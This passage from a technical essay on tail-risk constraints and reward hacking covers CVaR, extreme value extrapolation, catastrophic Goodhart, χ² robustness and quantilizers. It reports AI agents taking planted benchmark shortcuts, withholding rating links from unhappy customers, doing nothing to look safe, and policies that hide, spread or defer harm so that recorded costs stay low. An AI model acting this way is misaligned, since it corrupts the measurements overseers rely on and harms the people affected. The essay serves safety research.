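The user still has to choose CVaR's risk level, α, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that no field has a universally accepted procedure for doing so. Practitioners usually follow a regulation or try several values, and energy applications often use levels between 0.1 and 0.01. Trying several values shows how much a policy's recorded tail depends on α, but it cannot show the effect of a failure that is missing from the sample. An adjustable α also lets a user make the model less cautious, so Liu and colleagues recommend that operators in fields such as medicine limit users to a validated range and log their choices.

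These risk levels are also far larger than one in a million. At α = 0.1, a one-in-a-million response has a weight of 0.00001 in the tail average. If it scored 20 points below the others, it would lower the average by 0.0002, about a thousandth of the variation between seeds on Safe-RLHF. The theorem on untested risk levels covers only levels within the training range, so it does not support setting α to 0.001 after training at 0.1 and above.

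### Extrapolating the tail

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with the largest values in a sample, offers a way to use moderately bad episodes to estimate much worse ones. For many distributions, the amounts by which costs exceed a high threshold u approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution. Its scale σ sets the typical size of the excess, and its shape ξ determines how slowly large excesses become rare. At ξ = 0 they become rare exponentially, and a larger ξ means a heavier tail. If ξ is between 0 and 1 and the VaR is above u, then:

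CVaR_α(C) ≈ u + σ/(1 − ξ) × [1 + (s^ξ − 1)/ξ], where s = P(C > u)/α

Suppose 100 of 2,000 test episodes had costs above u = 50, and the fitted scale is 10. The table shows how the estimate changes with ξ if the scale stays at 10.

| Shape ξ | Estimated CVaR, α = 0.002 | Estimated CVaR, α = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 119 | 544 |
| 0.4 | 176 | 3,183 |
| 0.6 | 321 | 27,523 |

A hundred excesses are too few to tell which row is right. With a standard fitting method, the standard deviation of the estimated shape is about (1 + ξ)/√k for k excesses. For ξ = 0.4 and k = 100 this is 0.14, so a 95% interval runs from about 0.13 to 0.67 and includes the shapes in all three rows. The rows' answers differ by a factor of less than three at α = 0.002, but by a factor of about 50 at one in a million.

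The threshold u is also hard to choose. It must be high enough for the approximation to hold, but raising it leaves fewer excesses to fit. Gao and colleagues set their threshold at the mean cost, which is low for a theory about extremes. They also reuse extreme episodes from earlier versions of the policy, correcting for how the policy has changed since.

Davar and colleagues applied this kind of extrapolation to reinforcement learning in 2024. In a test with 2,000 episodes and α = 0.002, the ordinary CVaR estimate used only four episodes. Extrapolation found the best policy faster, and its advantage grew as the tail got heavier. But they had generated the costs from a generalised Pareto distribution, so the tail had exactly the shape the method assumes. In a more realistic financial test, extrapolation was also more accurate, especially with 1,000 simulated price paths instead of 10,000,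 though neither method converged to the true optimum. Their algorithm re-estimates the tail once for every parameter in the policy, so it is impractical for neural networks.

Pérez Mendoza and Godin removed that obstacle in October 2026 by calculating the effect of all parameters together. They trained a neural network to limit a bank's losses on an option that becomes expensive when a stock price jumps, using α = 0.001. On 100,000 ordinary price paths, extrapolation made almost no difference, and the average loss was −1.31 (a small profit) with or without it. On 3,000 paths from the most extreme 0.1% of option payoffs, extrapolation reduced the average loss from 17.49 to 10.03 and the largest loss from 114 to 84.

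Such paths are so rare that reducing the loss by about 7.5 on each lowers the overall average loss by less than 0.01. Pérez Mendoza and Godin warn that their result does not show an equal reduction in risk under ordinary market conditions. In a separate experiment, both methods reached a similar CVaR, the quantity they were minimising, after about 20 of 50 rounds of training. However, the advantage on extreme paths persisted across training sets of 50,000 to 400,000 paths, which correspond to 50 to 400 tail observations.

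Language model scores make extrapolation harder. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, estimated the tail shape, ξ, of toxicity scores for four open-weight models. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's inputs appeared to raise ξ from 0.69 to 0.97. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank from 0.28 to 0.009. The pilot's fit had passed a standard test, so passing such a test does not show that the sample is large enough. If the threshold selects the worst 5% of scores, reliably detecting a difference of 0.1 in ξ between two models takes at least 31,400 prompts for each.

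The scorer can also distort the estimated shape parameter ξ. The toxicity scores in Zhou's tests lie between 0 and 1, but the fit for one model gave ξ = 1.21, which implies an infinite average for a number that cannot exceed 1. Zhou then converted the scores to log-odds, which have no maximum, and refit with a higher threshold. The new estimates of ξ were between about −0.18 and 0 for all four models. Extrapolation from such scores can therefore depend more on the scorer's scale than on how severe the harm is.

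A more basic assumption is that catastrophes lie on the same curve as milder failures. This is plausible for an option, where larger price jumps cause larger losses, but less so for the robot whose scrapes each cost 20 and whose injuries cost 400. No one could infer a cost of 400 from a test that included the scrapes but missed the injuries. If injuries have a separate cause, such as a sensor fault, even perfect data on scrapes will not predict them.

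### Sampling rare responses more often

For language models, designers can sample rare responses more often and then correct for the oversampling. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) alters a model's internal activations to create an unsafe version, draws responses from it, and reweights them according to how likely the original model is to produce them. With 500 samples, this method can estimate probabilities of harm of about one in 10,000. At that rate, 500 ordinary samples would have a 5% chance of including even one harmful response, and finding none would support an upper limit no lower than 0.6%.

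This technique, called importance sampling, helps when harmful responses to a given prompt are rare. Designers still have to supply the dangerous prompts, and the estimate can miss a kind of harm that the unsafe version rarely produces.

Jones and colleagues extrapolate from the highest probabilities in a small test to extend the estimate to more prompts. When they forecast the riskiest of 90,000 prompts from a test of 900, 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the actual value. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) fine-tunes an agent so that such forecasts fit it better, but allows a task's risk score to change only if it falls. It also warns that safety training can lower every score by the same factor without changing the tail's shape, so a forecast that was too low can remain too low.

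### Guarantees and combinations of risk levels

Other work asks how many samples an algorithm needs to get close to the policy it is aiming for. Liang and Yu (2026), in *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees*, study diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise from it step by step. They leave the model unchanged and steer each step towards outputs that minimise:

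(1 − λ) E[C] + λ CVaR_α(C) + a penalty for departing from the original model

For a fixed CVaR threshold η, this amounts to changing the cost of each output. With λ = 0.5 and α = 0.1, each unit of cost below η counts as 0.5 and each unit above it as 5.5. The system generates several candidates at every step and favours those likely to lead to a low adjusted cost. Finding η then requires a search over a single number.

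Liang and Yu prove a limit on how far the resulting distribution of outputs can be from the intended one, given the number of samples. They measure this distance by total variation, the largest difference in the probability of any event. The proof requires costs within a known range and exact sampling at each step. If the total variation is 0.01, a catastrophe that the intended distribution produces once in a million outputs could still occur in up to about 1% of outputs. The intended distribution also does not have to meet a cost budget. Their experiments with the image generator Stable Diffusion improved the tail of scores for compressibility and visual appeal, so they provide no direct evidence about harm.

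The objective does show a sensible way to avoid relying on a single α. The mean is CVaR at α = 1, so Liang and Yu are weighting two risk levels. Designers could add more levels to the sum, but an improvement at one level could offset a deterioration at another. A separate budget for each level avoids this. With budgets of 25 at α = 0.1 and 100 at α = 0.01, the earlier robot that learned to scrape furniture more gently would meet the first budget but exceed the second, because it still injures bystanders.

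Smaller risk levels also magnify errors in the cost signal, and every additional level needs its own data. If designers added a third constraint at α = 0.0001, they would need 100,000 episodes to have ten in that tail.

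## How optimisation exploits an imperfect cost

The bounds on unrecorded harm assumed a fixed policy. Their error term ε is the harm that the cost signal misses, averaged over the episodes that one policy produces, so it changes when the policy does. Training replaces the policy that designers checked with one that has a high reward and a low recorded cost. If some kind of harm earns reward and adds nothing to the recorded cost, training will tend to make it more common.

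### Selection for unrecorded harm

Suppose a delivery robot can save time with either of two shortcuts. Both earn the same extra reward and cause a harm of 1,000, but the cost signal records the harm from only one of them. With α = 0.1 and d = 25, the constraint limits the recorded shortcut to 0.25% of episodes but lets the robot take the unrecorded one in every episode. If the robot took the unrecorded shortcut once in 2,000 episodes before training, designers who checked the signal then would have found ε = 0.5 and concluded that the actual tail cost could exceed the budget by at most 5. Once fully trained, the robot takes that shortcut in every episode, which raises ε to 1,000.

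A constraint can also cause harm to go unrecorded. Suppose the earlier robot, whose contact sensor misses one side, injures a bystander whenever it squeezes past. Passing on the covered side earns a reward of 10, passing on the uncovered side earns 9, and waiting earns 5. Without a constraint, the robot passes on the covered side and the sensor records the injuries. Under a constraint, the best policy is to pass on the uncovered side almost every time, which injures as many people as before but keeps most of the injuries out of the data.

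Training favours a harm that the cost doesn't record only when that harm comes with higher reward. It tends to reduce an unrecorded harm that gets in the way of the task. The harms that are dangerous to leave out of the cost are therefore those that come with working faster, skipping checks or pleasing whoever gives the score.

Partial training is enough to separate the recorded tail from the actual one. Consider a policy with three kinds of episode:

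| Share of episodes | Recorded cost | Actual harm |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 | 1,000 |
| 10% | 10 | 10 |
| 88% | 0 | 0 |

At α = 0.1, the worst tenth by recorded cost consists of ordinary episodes that cost 10 each, so the recorded CVaR is 10 and the policy passes. The worst tenth by actual harm consists of all the episodes with a harm of 1,000 and enough episodes with a harm of 10 to make up the rest. Its average is (0.02 × 1,000 + 0.08 × 10)/0.1 = 208, more than eight times the budget. A smaller α widens the gap. At α = 0.02, the recorded CVaR is still 10, but the actual CVaR is 1,000.

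### The blind spot of tail training

Tail training learns from the episodes with the worst recorded results. In Chaudhary and colleagues' risk-averse RLHF, the update formula weights each response by how far its score falls below the batch's α-quantile and gives responses above it zero weight. In a batch of 1,000 episodes with the proportions above, the worst hundred are those with a recorded cost of 10, and they include none of the 20 harmful episodes.

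Ordinary training would include those 20 episodes but assign them zero cost, so it would not discourage them either. This scoring error matters more for designers who read the hundred worst-scoring episodes, because they would find only minor faults.

### The partial protection of a tail objective

A tail objective also removes one incentive to exploit a faulty scorer. Liu and colleagues trained one language model for many risk levels, using a form of CVaR in which a response earns no extra credit for scoring above the threshold η. If η is 2, a response that scores 30 counts the same as one that scores 3. Training that maximises the average score would favour the response that scores 30, even if that score were a mistake.

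Learned scorers often rate a response that exploits them above a sound one. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open reward models on pairs of responses, one sound and one altered to exploit the scorer. The models' average rates of scoring the sound response higher ranged from 67.5% to 84.1%. On one kind of alteration, called hedge stripping, one model scored the sound response higher in only 21.4% of pairs.

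The protection disappears when the honest response scores badly. The table shows how much each objective gains per response when training replaces an honest response with one that the scorer overrates, for η = 2 and α = 0.1. The gains are not weighted by how often the replacement happens.

| Honest score | Score of the overrated response | Gain in the average score | Gain in the tail objective |
|---|---|---|---|
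| 3 | 30 | 27 | 0 |
| −5 | 30 | 35 | 70 |
| −5 | 100 | 105 | 70 |

In the second row, the tail objective counts only the seven points up to the threshold but divides them by α. In general, it gives the stronger incentive to exploit a scorer when the honest response falls below the threshold and the overrating is less than 1/α times the shortfall, and the weaker incentive when honest responses are already acceptable or the scorer's errors are very large. A tail objective should therefore reduce exploitation on easy prompts but may increase it on hard ones, where designers most want an honest answer.

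This conclusion comes from comparing the two objectives, and no experiment appears to have measured whether tail training increases or reduces gaming. The self-contradictory film review from Chaudhary and colleagues fits the pattern. The ordinary RLHF model continued the same prompt in a hostile tone and scored −2.84, against 0.29 for the risk-averse model. A single example is weak evidence of how often this happens.

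A tail constraint offers less protection than a tail objective. Training under a tail constraint still maximises the average reward over all episodes, so any overestimate of the reward counts in full. The protection applies only to the cost, where lowering the recorded value for an episode that already has a low cost gains nothing.

### Passing the constraint without becoming safer

The simplest way to keep recorded cost low is to do nothing. Tetteh and Fleming's four-legged robot did something close to this when it met the tail constraint with a reward of −628. Language models can also look safer by not attempting the work. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents machine-learning tasks that each contained a planted shortcut, which raised the score on a public test but failed on hidden data. Kimi K2.5 took the shortcut in 20.8% of runs, the lowest rate of seven agents.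 But 99 of its 178 judged runs recorded no experiment, and it took the shortcut in 46.8% of the rest. Kimi's inactivity did not come from training under a constraint, so the case shows only that inactivity can improve a safety measurement.

A policy can also satisfy the constraint by spreading harm over many episodes. A harm of 2,500 in one episode out of 100 gives a CVaR of 250 at α = 0.1. A harm of 25 in every episode adds up to the same total, but the CVaR is 25, so the policy passes. This distinction makes sense for scraped furniture, but not for harms that accumulate, such as leaking a confidential database a few records at a time.

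Finally, harm can occur after the episode ends. In the setup of Chaudhary and colleagues, an episode ends when the model finishes its text or reaches a length limit, and the reward model scores the text once. If the text is a program with a security flaw, any harm comes later, when someone runs it. Longer episodes would include some of this harm, and designers could also penalise a hazard when the system creates it. Spreading and deferring harm are both possible because of how designers define an episode, but nobody appears to have documented a policy that learned to do either in response to a tail constraint.

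*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tests for a related behaviour, in which a model influences which episodes receive a score. The models acted as customer service agents, with instructions to send each customer a link for rating the conversation. A model counted as gaming if it left out the link more often for hostile customers than for friendly ones.

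Withholding the rating link from unhappy customers would be very effective against a tail constraint. Suppose a tenth of customers have a bad experience, with a cost of 100, and the rest have a cost of 5. The CVaR at α = 0.1 is 100. If the model withholds the link from nine out of ten of the unhappy customers, they make up only about 1% of the ratings, and the recorded CVaR falls to about 15 even though the customers are no better off.

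### Extreme errors and the limit on drift

Developers of language models already try to limit the effect of scoring errors by penalising the KL divergence between the trained policy and the reference policy. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines when this penalty works, using a score U = V + X, where V is the true value of a response and X is the scorer's error. Whether the penalty works depends on whether X is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that very large errors become rare more slowly than exponentially.

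If it is, a policy can raise its average score as much as it likes while staying as close as it likes to the reference policy:

1. Choose a very high score t.
2. Raise the total probability of responses that score above t to c/t, and leave their relative frequencies unchanged.
3. The average score rises by roughly c or more, because a fraction c/t of responses now score at least t.
4. The KL divergence is roughly (c/t) × ln[(c/t)/P(U > t)]. With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks towards zero as t increases.

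The table gives the divergence for a gain of at least about 10 in the average score. The probability of a score above t is 1/t³ in the heavy-tailed case and e⁻ᵗ in the light-tailed case.

| Score threshold t | New probability of exceeding it | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.0024 | 10.0 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.00003 | 10.0 |

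In the second row, the heavy-tailed policy behaves like the reference policy in all but one response in 10,000. Its average score is much higher, but if its extreme scores are errors, it is no more useful than the reference policy. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. "Catastrophic" here means that optimisation gains no true value, whether or not the responses cause harm.

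More encouragingly, they also prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty makes the true value grow without limit. This can fail when the error depends on the true value. For example, they describe a scorer that is right on average at every level of quality, but noisy for middling responses and exact for the rest. Almost all the responses with the very highest scores are then middling ones that the scorer overrated, so optimising for higher scores soon stops improving quality.

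Researchers scored tens of thousands of token sequences with two reward models, which had about 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Most of the results fitted a light tail, and one was ambiguous. The researchers also searched for text that the larger model would overrate. Using the highest-scoring text they found in 1% of responses would have raised the average score by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of more than 13. They could not search every possible text, and they warn that errors in future reward models may have heavier tails.

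Even when the tail is heavy, they expect training to end more often in a policy other than the ones they construct. Their proof shows that the penalty does not rule out bad policies, but it does not establish how often training produces them.

Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart. A tail objective is close to a bounded reward, because reward above η adds nothing to it. The usual remedy is to clip all scores to a fixed range, but this discards information about both huge gains and huge losses, whereas a tail objective discards only the information about huge gains. In Kwa and colleagues' example, a trading agent with clipped rewards has no incentive to take account of either.

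### Guarantees from correlation

In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) assume that the score and the true reward have a correlation of r over the situations and actions that the reference policy encounters. They then look for the policy that does best under the least favourable true reward with that correlation.

Let P be the score and R the true reward, both rescaled to have a mean of zero and a variance of one under the reference policy. Let m be the average of P under the new policy, and let χ² be the average squared relative change in how often each situation and action occurs. The guarantee then follows in four steps:

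1. A correlation of r means that R = rP + √(1 − r²) Z, where Z has a variance of one and no correlation with P.
2. Raising the average of P from 0 to m raises the average of R by rm through the first term.
3. Some of the change in behaviour has nothing to do with P. Its size is √(χ² − m²), and in the worst case the average of Z falls by that amount.
4. The improvement in the true reward is therefore at least:

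rm − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − m²)

With r = 0.6 and m = 1, a policy that changes its behaviour as little as possible (χ² = 1) improves the true reward by at least 0.6. If other changes in behaviour raise χ² to 2, the bound falls to −0.2, so the policy may be worse than the one it replaced even though the score rose by the same amount.

The χ² penalty is much harder to evade than a KL penalty. In the first row of the previous table, the heavy-tailed policy raises the probability of extreme scores from one in a billion to 1%. Its KL divergence is 0.15, but its χ² is about 100,000.

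Liu, Sun and Zheng tested their method on traffic control, pandemic policy, glucose monitoring, a tomato-watering grid world and a language model. In the pandemic task, the score omitted a political cost that the true reward included, much as a cost signal can miss a harm. Their policies had better worst-case returns than those from an earlier method that penalises the same kind of drift, and competitive average true reward. The comparison favours their method because it uses the same worst case that their method optimises, with the same assumed r.

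A variant that assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features lost some of its advantage when the true reward included a feature missing from the score. A list of possible cost functions has the same weakness when it leaves out a harm.

The guarantee also does not cover anything the reference policy never does. Liu, Sun and Zheng note that the worst-case reward for such behaviour can be arbitrarily low. They exclude episodes containing it from their evaluation and report separately how often each policy produces them.

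Designers would also need to know r, which is hardest to measure when the unrecorded harm is rare. Suppose the reference policy incurs a correctly recorded cost of 10 in 10% of episodes, and causes an unrecorded harm of 1,000 in one episode out of 2,000. The correlation between recorded cost and actual harm is only about 0.13, but a sample of 1,000 episodes has a 61% chance of including no unrecorded harm, and the correlation would then appear perfect. Liu, Sun and Zheng train with several values of r and keep the one whose policy has the best worst-case return, rather than estimating r from data.

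### Gaming in recent models

Experiments on recent language models support the idea that training on imperfect scores makes gaming more common. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. In every pair, the trained model gamed its instructions more often, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% in coding settings and 43% in the others, which fits the heavy use of coding problems in this training. Part of the increase reflects ability, because some models could not get far enough in the harder tasks to game them before the training.

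Telling a model not to cheat reduces cheating only somewhat. In experiments by Prasad and colleagues, judges classified 57.1% of all runs as gaming. Adding a rule against the shortcuts reduced the rate from 60.2% to 54.0%. GPT-5.4 accounted for most of the improvement, with its rate falling from 62.2% to 37.8%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro gamed slightly more often with the rule than without it. For six of the seven agents, a separate judge found signs in at least 88% of gamed runs that the agent had recognised the problem, so ignorance does not explain these results.

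Gaming rates are far lower on other benchmarks. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), they ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 gamed in 69.4% and 76.1% of runs on BAITBENCH, but the two benchmarks' tasks differ too much for this to show that the newer models are more prone to gaming. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) reports that a model's rate in one setting does not predict its rate in another, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, warns against pooling rates from different tests.

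Comparisons within one test are more informative. In the survey's example, DeepSeek-V3 gamed in 0.6% of cases, while R1-Zero, a related model trained with reinforcement learning, gamed in 13.9% on the same test. However, more training does not always increase gaming. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for coding agents, found that Anthropic's reasoning models gamed less over time.

None of these studies trained a model with a tail constraint, but they show that gaming depends on both the training and the opportunity.

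### Limiting how hard the system optimises

If optimisation turns small errors into large ones, designers could optimise less. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015) describes a proposal by Jessica Taylor, a researcher there. A *quantilizer* starts from a base policy, such as a model of what people would do, and ranks its possible actions by expected reward. It then picks at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to how likely the base policy was to choose each action.

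This limits harm that nobody has specified. Let B(a) be the probability that the base policy takes action a, Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer takes it, and c any non-negative cost.

1. The quantilizer gives zero probability to actions outside the top fraction, and divides the probabilities of the others by q so that they add up to one. Therefore Q(a) ≤ B(a)/q for every action.
2. Multiplying both sides by c(a) preserves the inequality, because c(a) is not negative.
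3. Adding up over all actions gives:

E_Q[c] ≤ E_B[c]/q

With q = 0.1, the expected cost is at most ten times that of the base policy, and with q = 0.01 it is at most 100 times. The derivation does not require knowing c, so the bound holds for actual harm as well as recorded cost. The delivery robot that took its unrecorded shortcut once in 2,000 episodes would take it at most once in 200 as a quantilizer with q = 0.1, compared with every time after full training.

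No other method can give the same guarantee as a quantilizer and earn more reward. If a method made some action more than 1/q times as likely as the base policy does, a cost that falls only on that action would break the bound. Every method with the guarantee must therefore keep each action's probability within this limit, and a quantilizer earns the most reward possible within it by raising the probabilities of the best actions to the maximum first.

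A quantilizer's limit on each action also blocks the policies in the catastrophic Goodhart proof. Those policies make a few outputs millions of times as likely while keeping their average drift small, but a quantilizer with q = 0.1 can make no output more than ten times as likely.

Tail cost has a similar bound, because CVaR is the highest mean cost that a limited change in probabilities can produce. The quantilizer's actual CVaR at level α is at most the base policy's actual CVaR at level αq. For the delivery robot, with α = 0.1 and q = 0.1, this bound is the average harm in the base policy's worst 1% of episodes. That average is 50, which exceeds the budget of 25, so the designers would need q = 0.2.

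Quantilizing also limits performance. If the base policy's rewards follow a normal distribution, the top tenth of actions average about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean, and the top thousandth about 3.4. Moving from the top tenth to the top thousandth therefore less than doubles the gain, but makes the cost bound 100 times looser. At either setting, a quantilizer would almost never find an excellent solution that the base policy produces once in a trillion attempts, because it cannot distinguish that solution from an equally rare disaster.

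The guarantee also depends on the quality of the base policy. MIRI notes that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected value. An ordinary decision might carry a large risk of harm but be worthwhile because it has an equally large chance of benefit. A quantilizer can multiply the harm by 1/q without increasing the benefit.

Quantilizing limits a system less when it makes repeated decisions. If a system makes ten choices in a row and quantilizes each with q = 0.1, it can make a particular sequence ten billion times as likely as the base policy would. Designers can avoid this by treating a whole plan as one choice. For instance, the system can draw ten complete plans from the base policy and use the best, which makes no plan more than ten times as likely. But it must then predict how each plan would turn out before acting. If it has to decide step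 by step instead, and the designers divide the same tenfold allowance evenly over an episode of 1,000 steps, it can make each action only about 0.2% more likely than the base policy does.
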